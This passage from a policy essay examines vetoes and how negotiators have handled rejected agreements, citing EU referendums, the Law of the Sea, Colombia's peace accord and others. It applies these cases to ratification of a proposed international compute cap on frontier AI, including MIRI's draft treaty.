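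These majorities don't show that members liked the AI terms, because each vote covered the whole contract. The writers' 2026 contract requires studios to inform the union and negotiate if they use writers' work to train commercial AI systems, but it doesn't guarantee payment, according to Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026). The leaders of the guild's Committee of Black Writers voted against the contract, but Infobae reports their opposition as part of a dispute over health insurance. The actors' contract allows producers to use an AI performer only if it adds "significant additional value" over a live actor, according to Associated Press' *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). TheWrap notes that the two sides did not define this phrase. An actor who wanted a definition could vote against the omission only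 by rejecting the whole contract, including the pay rise and the pension merger.

Another problem is that low turnout allows a small share of members to reject a contract for everyone. About 18% of eligible actors voted yes in 2026, and a similar number of no votes could have blocked the contract. Large majorities were also common before AI became an issue. The union's members approved earlier film and television contracts with 92% of the vote in 2014, 76% in 2017 and 74% in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* (2023).

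Even so, a veto can influence a deal without anyone using it. Union members sometimes reject what their leaders have negotiated, as members of several American rail unions did in 2022. Leaders know this, so they have a reason to find out what members will accept before signing.

### Consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons

Any of the 128 parties to the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block its decisions, because they act by consensus. The Convention restricts particular types of weapon. For more than a decade, its parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

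In 2021 most countries at a review conference wanted to begin negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) names Russia, the United States, India and Israel as the main countries that prevented this. The organisation campaigns for a ban, but the countries disagreed publicly. The conference settled for ten days of meetings the next year to consider "possible measures".

A similar dispute arose at the next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Government experts will recommend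 whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

This is more than the 2021 conference achieved, because the experts' task is now to produce an instrument. But any party can still prevent it from becoming binding in 2028. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes Brazil's ambassador complaining that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

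The opponents could have avoided new obligations without a veto. A protocol to the Convention binds only the states that consent to it, so the United States could have let the others write one and then declined to join. Because decisions required consensus, it could also block rules for countries that wanted them. Governments may use such a veto because they fear that a widely accepted rule would put pressure on them later. They can also argue, with some justification, that a treaty without the main military powers would leave out the armies most likely to use these weapons.

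States that support a blocked agreement can negotiate it elsewhere. Countries that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions left the consensus talks and wrote separate treaties, although the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. In October 2026, according to Anews, 163 states supported a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Those states could also write a separate treaty.

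A government's veto over the text is therefore only as strong as the other governments' need for it to take part. If Portugal blocked a compute cap, the other 32 governments could adopt the same text at a new conference. They would gain little by doing so without the United States or China.

### MIRI's Executive Council

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the vetoes over later decisions to the United States and China. They are the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the head of a technical body. The Council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties may join the Council's debates if invited, but they have no vote.

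The draft defends this arrangement as reflecting where frontier AI is developed. It adds that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to consent, which fits Tsebelis's theory. It also allows for more Council members, whom the parties would choose by negotiation.

The two governments would have considerable power over everyone else's research. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a run of 10²² operations in around a week. A Brazilian university that wanted to train slightly longer would need both governments' consent. Either could refuse, and the article on training doesn't require a reason. An American inspector might refuse because of a safety concern, or to protect an American company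 from competition. Negotiators could make abuse harder by requiring written reasons and letting the university appeal.

The vetoes would also make it difficult to tighten the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued despite the treaty's ban on some research, an unchanged threshold would permit more capable models every year, and a government could loosen the limit by refusing to revise it. Negotiators could instead let an emergency reduction stay in force until both governments agreed to end it. Both would then need to trust the head of the technical body, since neither could undo a mistaken reduction alone.

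The draft also gives the Council the task of approving challenge inspections, which a party requests when it suspects cheating. If the consensus rule applied to them, China could block an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it.

Countries outside the Council could still stay out of the treaty or leave it. The Netherlands, unlike Portugal, could use that threat to bargain, because other countries would want its help in controlling exports of chip-making machines. The draft would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out, so many governments might join a treaty they had little power to influence.

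### Which parties need a veto over a frontier AI deal?

The decision to give a party a veto should rest on what the party could do to the agreement by refusing, and whether a power weaker than a veto would protect its interests well enough. These criteria are more useful than whether the party is affected, which is too broad a test, or how powerful it is, which is too crude.

| Candidate | What could happen without its consent | Most suitable power |
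|---|---|---|
| United States and China | The leading developers keep training larger models | A veto over entry into force and over raising the cap |
| Countries that supply chips or chip-making machines | Outsiders may still be able to buy them | A veto over new export duties for themselves |
| AI developers | They lobby against the cap, but governments can still enforce it | Consultation, with written answers |
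| Other states | The cap can still work if they don't host large training runs | A shared veto that no single state can use |
| The public | Voters may later elect a government that withdraws | A vote in the legislature, with advice from citizens |

Chip suppliers are the hardest case. An agreement may need South Korea's help to keep high-bandwidth memory from outsiders, but that doesn't justify giving South Korea a veto over how inspectors check a data centre in Texas. A veto limited to its own export-control obligations would protect its industry with less burden on the other parties. A separate arrangement with Taiwan could similarly require Taiwan's consent to any inspection of its factories.

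Negotiators should listen to developers, who know the technology better than most officials. But a cap restricts what developers sell, and a veto would let them protect their profits even if everyone else were worse off. Developers' interests also differ, since a company that had fallen behind might welcome a cap on its rivals, while the leader might call the same cap unworkable. Publishing developers' comments would let governments compare their claims.

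Public referendums in all 33 countries would add 33 vetoes, and the union votes suggest that the results would reveal little about what voters think of any single term. Citizens could contribute more before the text is final. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist known for her work on citizens' assemblies, sets out a plan to include the public. In these assemblies, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, study an issue and make recommendations. They could tell negotiators which risks they would accept and why. Legislatures would still decide whether to approve the treaty.

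Other states could have a delaying veto. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them permanently. Under a compute cap, a third of the parties might be able to delay an increase by three months while the technical body answered their objections. They should not be able to delay a reduction, since a developer could use those months to finish a dangerous training run.

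Another option is **a double majority**, which requires separate majorities in two groups. When members of the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, can't reach consensus, a decision needs support from 60% of the participants and from donors who contributed 60% of the money. For the 33-state cap, the United States and China could form one group and the remaining 31 states the other. Each of the two countries would keep its veto, because a majority of two requires both votes. Raising the cap would also need at least 16 votes from the other group.

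This would be much less obstructive than 33 separate vetoes. If each of the 31 states had an independent 90% chance of accepting a change, there would be a 4% chance that all of them accepted it, but a more than 99.9% chance that at least 16 did. In practice their views would be linked, and many of them might reject a proposal for the same reason. The rule would let them block it in that case, but would not let a single state block it to get a payment or a favour.

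## What have negotiators done when one party rejected a finished deal?

When one party has rejected a finished deal, the others have explained the text, exempted the objector, rewritten or postponed the disputed part, or abandoned the deal. In an American labour dispute, Congress imposed the rejected deal. Some refusals have lasted only weeks, but the nuclear test ban has not taken effect after three decades because some governments still refuse to ratify it.

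| Agreement | Who refused | Vote | Response | Time from refusal to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht Treaty | Danish voters, June 1992 | 50.7% against | Exemptions and a second referendum | 11 months |
| Lisbon Treaty | Irish voters, June 2008 | 53.4% against | Guarantees and a second referendum | 16 months |
| EU–Ukraine agreement | Dutch voters, April 2016 | 61% against | Clarifications, then votes in parliament | 14 months |
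| EU–Canada trade deal | Wallonia's parliament, October 2016 | 46 to 16 against | Clarifications and a promised court case | 2 weeks |
| Law of the Sea Convention | The United States and three others, April 1982 | 130 to 4 in favour | A new agreement on seabed mining | 12 years to the new agreement; the United States has still not ratified |
| Colombian peace accord | Colombian voters, October 2016 | 50.2% against | A revised accord, approved by Congress | 2 months |
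| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Nobody | 124 to 0 in favour | Disputed annex left for later | Not yet open for signature |
| Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement | European Parliament, July 2012 | 478 to 39 against | Abandoned | Never |
| US rail contract | Members of four unions, autumn 2022 | Eight unions for, four against | Congress imposed it | Under 2 months |

These cases are famous, often because somebody rescued the deal. Agreements that failed after a refusal get less attention, so the table probably makes recovery look more common than it is.

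### Denmark gets exemptions

All twelve member states had to ratify the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union and prepared for a single currency. Denmark's constitution requires five sixths of the members of parliament, or a referendum, to approve any transfer of powers to an international body. Parliament backed the treaty by 130 votes to 25, too few to avoid a referendum. Voters then rejected it by 46,847 votes, according to *The Danish Yes to Maastricht and Edinburgh* (Svensson 1994).

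Danish voters worried about lost sovereignty, a common defence policy, the currency and the new European citizenship. Krunke (2005), in *From Maastricht to Edinburgh*, explains that because the result was close, the government did not have to work out exactly what the no vote meant. It needed to change only a few voters' minds, and hoped to do so by winning over the Socialist People's Party, the largest party that had opposed the treaty. That party and two others drafted a list of exemptions, and by late October seven of the eight parties in parliament had accepted it.

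The other eleven governments refused to reopen the treaty. At a summit in Edinburgh in December 1992, they agreed to a separate decision under which Denmark would stay out of the single currency and out of EU decisions with defence implications. The decision also stated that European citizenship would not replace national citizenship and that Denmark would cooperate on policing and justice as the treaty already provided. The European Council (1992), the regular meeting of the member states' leaders, called these arrangements "fully compatible" with the treaty. It also limited them to Denmark, so countries applying to join could not claim them. A British minister told Parliament that the decision was binding but did not require ratification, according to Hansard (1992), the official record of debates. No other legislature therefore had to vote again.

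Much of the decision restated rights Denmark already had under the treaty. A protocol let Denmark stay out of the single currency, and nothing in the treaty obliged it to join the Western European Union, a defence alliance. The legal scholars Deirdre Curtin and Ronald van Ooik argued that Danes had voted twice on exactly the same texts.

Krunke replies that settling an open question is a real change. Denmark could have left the choice about adopting the currency for later, but it gave notice immediately that it would not adopt it, and the government promised a referendum before giving up any of the exemptions. Later events support Krunke. Danes voted against joining the euro in 2000 and kept the defence exemption until they voted to end it in 2022.

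In May 1993, 56.7% of voters approved the treaty and the Edinburgh decision, but the exemptions did less to persuade the voters they were designed for. Svensson found that four out of five Socialist People's Party voters still voted no, against their leaders' advice. Social Democratic voters shifted more, from two thirds against to about half.

### Ireland gets guarantees and keeps its Commissioner

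Ireland was the only member state to hold a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty, which reorganised the EU's institutions. Two months after voters rejected it, Irish officials went to Copenhagen for advice, according to *The Treaty of Lisbon after the Second Irish Referendum* (Miller, 2009). A survey for the Irish government found that people had voted no or abstained mainly because they lacked information or worried about corporate tax, military neutrality, abortion and the loss of Ireland's permanent seat on the European Commission.

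Ireland won a substantive change on the Commission. The treaty would have cut the number of Commissioners to two thirds of the number of member states from 2014. In December 2008 the other governments agreed that each country would keep a Commissioner, which Irish ministers described to parliament as an adjustment to the treaty's "institutional balance" (Oireachtas (2008)). The governments could promise this without amending the treaty because it already allowed the leaders to change the number by unanimous decision. If the treaty had fixed the number, all 27 countries might have had to ratify an amendment.

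The other concessions were explanations of the treaty. The European Council's *Ireland and the Treaty of Lisbon* (2009) contains a legally binding decision that nothing in the treaty affected Irish neutrality, the EU's powers over tax, or the Irish constitution's provisions on the right to life. EU leaders promised to put these guarantees into a protocol when the next country joined. They stated that the protocol would "clarify but not change" the treaty, so no country would have to ratify Lisbon again.

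Supporters and opponents largely agreed that the guarantees changed little. A commentary in Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, welcomed them but argued that they covered points that should have been clear to voters from the start. Miller reports that Patricia McKenna, who chaired a group campaigning against the treaty, called the planned declarations "a devious ploy". But an explanation can still be useful, because someone who voted no for fear of conscription into a European army had a reason to reconsider once 27 governments had formally agreed that the treaty did not provide for it.

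In October 2009, 67.1% of Irish voters voted yes, and the treaty took effect that December. The guarantees only partly explain the result, because Ireland's banks had nearly collapsed between the two votes and membership of a larger economic bloc looked more valuable than it had in 2008.

### Is it fair to ask voters again?

Governments sometimes repeat a referendum after a no vote, but hardly ever after a yes vote. Critics see this as a refusal to accept the voters' answer. Svensson quotes the political scientist Nikolaj Petersen, who warned in 1993 that a second Danish vote on what was really the same treaty would be "democratically suspect".

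Supporters answer that voters were free to say no again, and that more of them took part the second time. Ireland had also voted twice on an earlier treaty, agreed at Nice, with a declaration on neutrality in between. The number of votes on each side, in thousands, shows how the three results changed:

| Treaty | No, first vote | No, second vote | Yes, first vote | Yes, second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
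| Maastricht, Denmark | 1,653 | 1,472 | 1,606 | 1,930 |
| Nice, Ireland | 528 | 535 | 453 | 906 |
| Lisbon, Ireland | 862 | 595 | 752 | 1,214 |

The no vote on Nice did not shrink, and the government won the second referendum because turnout rose from 35% to almost 50% and the yes vote doubled. The declaration on neutrality may have brought out some of the extra voters, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the number who objected. On Lisbon, however, the no vote fell by almost a third. These are net figures, so they don't show voters whose switches cancelled out.

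A second vote can also change what voters expect a no to bring. In 1992 Danes could reasonably hope that rejection would lead to a better treaty. By 1993 supporters were warning that ten or eleven countries would go ahead without Denmark and that its membership was at stake. Opponents replied that the treaty would collapse if Denmark refused again, because Britain would not ratify it either. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters will accept a proposal they like less when rejection looks worse. In a survey that Krunke cites, about a fifth of those who switched from no to yes believed the Edinburgh decision contained nothing new, so fear of isolation could explain their votes better than any concession.

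Svensson doubts that politicians simply manipulated the public. Educated voters changed their minds about as often as less educated ones, and attitudes towards European integration stayed fairly stable. The people least interested in politics changed their minds the most, as one would expect if they were easily led, but his sample included only 22 of them.

### The Netherlands asks its parliament instead

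After Dutch voters rejected an agreement on trade and political cooperation between the EU and Ukraine in April 2016, the Dutch government avoided a second referendum. The vote was advisory, and turnout was 32%, barely above the 30% needed for the result to count. Opponents worried that the agreement would lead to Ukraine joining the EU or cost the Netherlands money.

That December the EU's leaders adopted a decision that addressed Dutch concerns "in full conformity with" the agreement, a phrase quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *EU leaders adopt document contributing to Association Agreement ratification with Ukraine*. The decision confirmed that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for membership, promise it military aid, give Ukrainians a right to work in the EU or require extra money from member states. It bound all 28 EU countries but would lapse if the Dutch failed to ratify, according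 to the text in UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, told reporters that it "defines what the association agreement is and what it isn't", as Agence Europe's *EU hopes to have resolved Dutch problems with finalising association agreement* reports.

bne IntelliNews' *EU-Ukraine association deal declaration faces resistance in Dutch parliament* foresaw trouble at home, but both houses approved the agreement in 2017, and it took full effect that September. Ukraine did not have to approve anything again. In 2022 the EU made Ukraine a candidate for membership after Russia's full-scale invasion. This didn't contradict the 2016 decision, which had only established that the agreement itself contained no promise of candidacy. Dutch people who had voted no to keep Ukraine out of the EU had received an accurate statement about the text and no protection against what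 they feared.

### Wallonia holds up the trade deal with Canada

The EU and Canada had finished their trade agreement and set a date to sign it when Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, refused to consent. Belgium's federal government needed its regions' consent to sign, and the EU could not sign without Belgium. Walloon politicians objected mainly to special tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments, and they also wanted more protection for farmers and public services.

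After two weeks of talks, the negotiators produced a long interpretive statement by the EU and Canada without changing the agreement's text. Belgium also promised to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the tribunals were compatible with EU law. Wallonia's parliament then approved the signature by 58 votes to 5, and the leaders signed on 30 October 2016, three days late. In 2019 the Court found the tribunals compatible.

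Wallonia's strongest protection came from the provisional application of CETA, the EU-Canada trade agreement. Most of this mixed agreement has applied since September 2017, but the investor tribunals can't begin until every member state has ratified it. The governments could therefore start the parts that few people opposed and delay the most controversial one.

This arrangement has also weakened the effect of later rejections. Cyprus's parliament voted against the agreement in 2020, but the government never notified the EU that ratification had permanently failed, so trade with Canada continued on the new terms. This gave businesses stability but left the parliament's vote with almost no practical effect. A legislature that expects its government not to report a rejection may want to vote before provisional application begins.

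### Rewriting the rules on seabed mining

The negotiators of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, who met from 1973 to 1982, tried to settle the rules for nearly every use of the oceans in one package. Naval powers got passage through straits, coastal states got control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and developing countries got a share in deep-seabed minerals. Article 309 bans reservations except where another article expressly allows them, so a state could not ratify the navigation rules while excluding the mining rules.

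The Reagan administration disliked the mining rules. They would have limited production and required private companies to sell technology to the Enterprise, a mining company owned by a new international authority. They would also have let a later conference change the system by a three-quarters majority, even for states that opposed the changes. The United States demanded a vote on the whole text and lost, but most other industrialised countries also stayed out through the 1980s.

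The UN Secretary-General opened informal talks on the mining rules in 1990. Metal prices had stayed low, so seabed mining looked far less urgent than it had in the 1970s, and many governments now preferred market-based rules. In November 1993 the Convention received its sixtieth ratification, which meant it would enter into force a year later and gave the talks a deadline. Almost all the ratifications had come from developing countries, which would have to pay for the new authority themselves if the industrialised countries stayed out.

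In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty by 121 votes to none. It is officially an agreement on "implementation" of the mining rules, but it removed several of them. The duty to sell technology and the limits on production no longer apply, the Enterprise has to work through joint ventures, and member states don't have to finance its mines. The 1994 agreement also guarantees the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joins. If the two treaties conflict, the newer one prevails.

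The drafters also avoided the Convention's slow amendment procedure. Any state that joined the Convention after July 1994 automatically accepted the new agreement. A state that had already ratified the Convention could sign the agreement and would be bound a year after its adoption unless it objected. Governments applied the agreement provisionally from the day the Convention took effect, so the original mining rules were never in force without it.

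Germany joined in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The Convention now has about 170 parties, but the United States has not joined. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. The other governments had satisfied an American administration but not the senators whose consent was needed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, without waiting for the international authority.

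### Colombia revises its peace accord

Colombia's government and the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army, signed a peace accord in September 2016 after half a century of fighting. Six days later voters narrowly rejected it, on a turnout of about 37%. The accord was not a treaty between states, and the constitution did not require President Santos to hold the vote. Opponents, led by former president Álvaro Uribe, objected that guerrilla commanders who confessed to serious crimes could avoid ordinary prison and run for office.

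The two sides signed a revised accord on 24 November. It required the FARC to list its assets and use them to compensate victims, removed foreign judges from the special tribunal, and gave more detail on how convicted commanders would lose their freedom of movement. It did not put them in ordinary prisons or ban them from politics. Santos sent the revised accord to Congress instead of to voters. After Uribe's supporters walked out, both houses approved it unanimously.

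The FARC handed over its weapons in 2017, although some of its fighters later returned to war. The accord survived, but its opponents could fairly complain that this was achieved by avoiding another referendum. Santos argued that a ceasefire between two armies might not last through another campaign.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

After COVID-19, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) negotiated a Pandemic Agreement that no country rejected. They postponed one dispute so that it would not block the rest of the text. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes how they settled nearly everything by April 2025 but left the details of one system for an annex. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and would share the resulting vaccines and treatments. Slovakia forced a vote in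 committee, where no country voted against the agreement and 11 abstained. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted it the next day, 20 May 2025.

Under Article 31 of the agreement that WHO (2025) adopted, states can't sign it until the Assembly has adopted the annex. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force. Postponing the hardest question let governments announce an agreement but not start using the parts they had settled. The Assembly has asked states to follow the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic begins before it enters into force.

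The working group missed its first deadline and reported in May 2026 that it needed more time, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). One reason for the deadlock, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, is a dispute over anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developed countries want to allow it, but developing countries fear they would then have no way to make companies share the vaccines developed from the data they hand over.

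The group's ninth meeting ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026 without a finished annex. Its members now aim to have one ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They have planned three more sessions for January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Eighteen months after the agreement was adopted, nobody has signed or ratified it because nobody is yet allowed to.

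The negotiators could have opened the main agreement for signature and left pathogen sharing for a later protocol, which only willing states would join. But developing countries would then have risked accepting the other duties, such as better disease surveillance, before they knew what they would receive in return. Tying signature to the annex protects their bargaining position, but it also lets a dispute over pathogen sharing delay the rest of the agreement.

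### ACTA dies without the EU

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) would have set common rules against fake goods and online copyright infringement. The EU, the United States, Japan and eight other countries negotiated it largely in secret. After the EU signed in January 2012, tens of thousands of people protested in European cities. They feared that internet companies would have to police their users, and health groups warned that customs officers might seize legitimate generic medicines.

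The European Commission asked the EU's Court of Justice whether ACTA respected fundamental rights and urged the European Parliament to wait for the answer. Parliament refused and rejected the agreement that July. Many members thought the wording was so vague that a court ruling could not reassure them about how governments would use the agreement. The Commission withdrew its question to the Court in December.

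ACTA could legally have entered into force without the EU, since it required six ratifications and nine other signatories could have supplied them. Only Japan ratified, so the EU's refusal had much the same effect as a veto. The remaining governments had less to gain from common standards that Europe's large market didn't adopt, and they had seen how unpopular the agreement could become.

Four years after the agreement ended, the United States and its partners signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which included similar rules on enforcing copyright.

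### Congress imposes a rail contract

In September 2022, American railways and leaders of the unions representing about 115,000 workers reached a deal that raised pay by 24% over five years. Many workers objected that it gave them no paid sick leave. Members of eight unions accepted the deal, but members of four rejected it. The unions were expected to honour each other's picket lines, so a strike by one could have stopped most freight trains in the country.

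Congress can settle railway disputes by law, and President Biden asked it to do so. The House approved the contract by 290 votes to 137 and the Senate by 80 to 15, and Biden signed the bill on 2 December, a week before a strike could begin. In a separate vote, the House supported adding seven days of sick leave. The Senate voted 52 to 43 in favour, short of the 60 votes needed. The four unions whose members had rejected the contract were therefore bound by it, without the added sick leave, which was the change they wanted most. Over the following year, several large railways agreed to paid sick leave in separate deals with individual unions.

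No legislature like the US Congress can impose a treaty on governments that reject it. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

### Why did only some texts change?

Governments left the main text alone in the four European cases that ended in approval, but negotiators rewrote it in the Colombian and seabed cases. One possible explanation is the number of parties that would have had to approve a new text. More than a dozen countries had already completed their parliamentary votes on Lisbon when Ireland rejected it, and all of them would have had to consider an amended treaty again. In Colombia only two parties had to agree to the changes, and they did so in weeks.

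Starting again with a new treaty can take years. France and the Netherlands rejected the European Constitution, an earlier attempt to reform the EU, in referendums in 2005, and neither government asked its voters a second time. The member states instead wrote much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which every one of them then had to ratify. Lisbon entered into force four and a half years after the French vote.

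What each country objected to also made a difference. Denmark could stay out of the single currency while its neighbours adopted it, so the other governments could exempt it without changing their own obligations. The United States objected to how the seabed authority would make decisions and what it could demand from every mining company. Exempting the United States would have left that system in place for everyone else and given American companies an advantage that no other industrialised country was likely to accept.

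## How should a partial rejection of a frontier AI agreement be handled?

If one of the 33 governments refused to ratify the compute cap, the others could respond in seven ways. They could clarify the disputed term, compensate the refuser, exempt it from the term, drop the term for everyone, proceed without the refuser, renegotiate the main bargain, or abandon the agreement. The best choice depends on whether the refuser is an essential party, whether the agreement can work without the rejected term, what kind of objection the refuser has, and how much harm delay would do while AI advances.

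### Four tests

The other governments should first work out what they need from the country that refused and whether anyone else could supply it. The United States and China are essential to the whole cap, but a country can also be essential for a single purpose. For example, the others might not care whether a country trains AI models but still depend on it to keep chip-making machines away from those outside the agreement.

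A disputed term is separable, and so suitable for an opt-out, if the other parties would still keep to the cap even if the refusing party did not accept that term.

A parliament that rejects part of an agreement may object to what a term means, to what it would get in return, or to the term on principle. In the first case, it fears the text requires something the negotiators never intended. In the second, it understands the term and would accept it in exchange for something else. In the third, no offer will change its position. Governments sometimes claim to object on principle when they are hoping for a better offer. The other parties can test this by making a specific offer that expires on a fixed date. If a parliament rejects a written assurance on exactly the point it complained about, its objection was probably never about meaning.

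Delay weakens the cap because algorithms improve in the meantime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes sudden jumps on top of a steady threefold improvement each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold. A later MIRI analysis, from December 2025, suggests that "catch-up" progress, the fall in compute needed to match what others have already achieved, might be as fast as 60-fold a year. The table applies both rates to delays that followed earlier rejections.

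| Length of delay | Reduction in computation needed at 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (Wallonia) | 1.04 times | 1.2 times |
| 11 months (Denmark) | 2.7 times | 43 times |
| 16 months (Ireland) | 4.3 times | 235 times |

At the faster rate, a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations to copy a leading model today would need only about 4 × 10²³ after 16 months, far below a cap of 10²⁵. The 60-fold figure may be too high, but even the slower rate would noticeably weaken a cap while a government prepared a second referendum.

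The first three answers point to a response:

| Objection | Refuser is not essential | Refuser is essential |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Clarify | Clarify |
| Price | Compensate if that costs less than its absence, otherwise proceed without it | Compensate |
| Principle, and the term is separable | Exempt it | Exempt it, or sever the term if others would not keep it alone |
| Principle, and the term is not separable | Proceed without it | Renegotiate, and stop if that fails |

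How long to keep trying to bring in a party that rejects the agreement depends on how harmful delay would be. That harm doesn't always justify going ahead without the party, because if its participation is essential, an agreement that excludes it gains little time.

### An imagined Dutch refusal

Suppose the cap takes effect after 20 ratifications, including those of the United States and China, and 32 governments ratify. In this invented case, the Dutch parliament accepts the cap but rejects the chapter on inspections, which would let inspectors into large data centres and ASML's factories. Dutch politicians fear that Chinese inspectors would learn how to build ASML's lithography machines. The treaty bans reservations, so the Netherlands can't ratify it without that chapter.

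The cap can start without the Netherlands, but the other governments need it to prevent developers from moving large training runs to Dutch data centres and to stop ASML from selling chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty. The United States could limit those sales itself, because ASML's American subsidiary Cymer makes the machines' light sources and American law claims control over some foreign products that contain American technology. But a long fight with the Dutch government would be a poor substitute for its help. The Netherlands is therefore close to essential for export controls, but otherwise an ordinary party.

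The inspection chapter also has two parts. Data-centre inspections can't be separated from the cap, but factory inspections might be, because ASML sells only about 50 of its most advanced machines a year and inspectors could count them elsewhere. Each machine needs mirrors from the German company Zeiss and an American light source. If 50 sets of mirrors left Germany and only 46 machines reached chip factories open to inspectors, four machines would be unaccounted for. Some mirrors are used for repairs, so the Dutch would also have to share ASML's repair records.

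If the objection turns out to be about what the chapter means, the parties could jointly declare that inspectors may check ASML's shipping area and sales records but not its design offices. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of such an agreement between all the parties. No other parliament would ordinarily have to vote again, provided the declaration explained the chapter without changing it.

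If the Dutch object because of what they could lose, the other parties could offer compensation for proven leaks of trade secrets and let the Dutch turn away individual inspectors. Similarly, under MIRI's draft, inspectors for challenge inspections need the inspected government's approval. Each government receives at most 20 of these inspections a year, but it must open the site within 24 hours.

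If Dutch politicians reject foreign inspectors in ASML's factories on principle, the other parties should exempt those factories and count parts instead. They should not drop factory inspections for everyone, because the Dutch exemption depends on the checks in Germany and the United States. All the parties would have to agree to the exemption, and some might need another vote at home.

The Dutch parliament might also refuse inspections of data centres. The Netherlands would then have to stay outside the treaty, but under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention it could still accept a single obligation from the treaty by agreeing to it expressly in writing. It could promise to license ASML's exports only to factories that inspectors can enter. Article 37 would then prevent it from revoking the promise without the parties' consent, unless they and the Netherlands had agreed otherwise. The parties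 could meanwhile refuse to ship large numbers of AI chips to the Netherlands, which would make it harder to carry out a secret training run there.

The governments could take several months for these talks because the cap would already apply to the other 32. A country that bought an ASML machine would also still need years to build a factory around it and produce many chips.

The Dutch would have some leverage. Forethought, a research organisation, has suggested that countries supplying chips and chip-making equipment could threaten to sell to China instead of the United States unless they get access to American frontier AI. It admits that this is far outside mainstream politics today. The threat would be much weaker once the United States and China had both joined the cap, because hardly any other country could make good use of the equipment.

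### If somebody else refused

If the US Senate rejected inspections of American data centres, the other countries could not go ahead without the United States, a leading AI state, or keep the cap on AI development without the inspections. They could explain the inspection term to the senators, or offer them something in return for accepting it, as President Obama did over New START. They could also renegotiate the inspection methods. If none of this worked, they should abandon the agreement, since China would not accept a cap that left American developers free.

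Governments could still continue some cooperation after a partial rejection. MIRI's draft describes earlier stages that need less trust. Washington and Beijing would begin by promising not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals or banks with AI. Later they would warn each other before very large training runs and exchange annual confidential reports on the purpose, hardware and location of their most powerful systems. The reports would leave out model weights and algorithms.

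MIRI's *The Coalition* expresses hope that rivals can unite against a shared danger, citing Churchill's support for the Soviet Union against Germany and the alliance between China's Communists and Nationalists against Japan. But both alliances formed after an invasion had made the danger clear. A government that rejects a cap because it doubts the danger of AI has seen no evidence that convincing, and waiting for it could be fatal.

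If a state with little compute, such as Portugal, refused, the others should offer an explanation or a modest payment and then go ahead. They would still have to watch its chip imports, because its small stock of chips is reassuring only while other countries control what it can buy. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as assumed earlier, about 1,600 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in six months. They would cost about $50 million at MIRI's 2025 price. A run a hundred times larger would need 160,000 chips and about $5 billion, which would be much harder to hide.

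If a major developer rejects the agreement, its own government must deal with the refusal, because companies do not ratify treaties. If an American developer announced that it would ignore the cap, the United States would have to stop it or be in breach, even if an American court had suspended the law that enforced the cap. Before they ratify, governments can reduce this risk by passing the law and letting companies challenge it in court. They should answer a developer's technical complaints, since it may be right that a definition covers harmless work. But if they pay one company to comply, its competitors will ask for money too.

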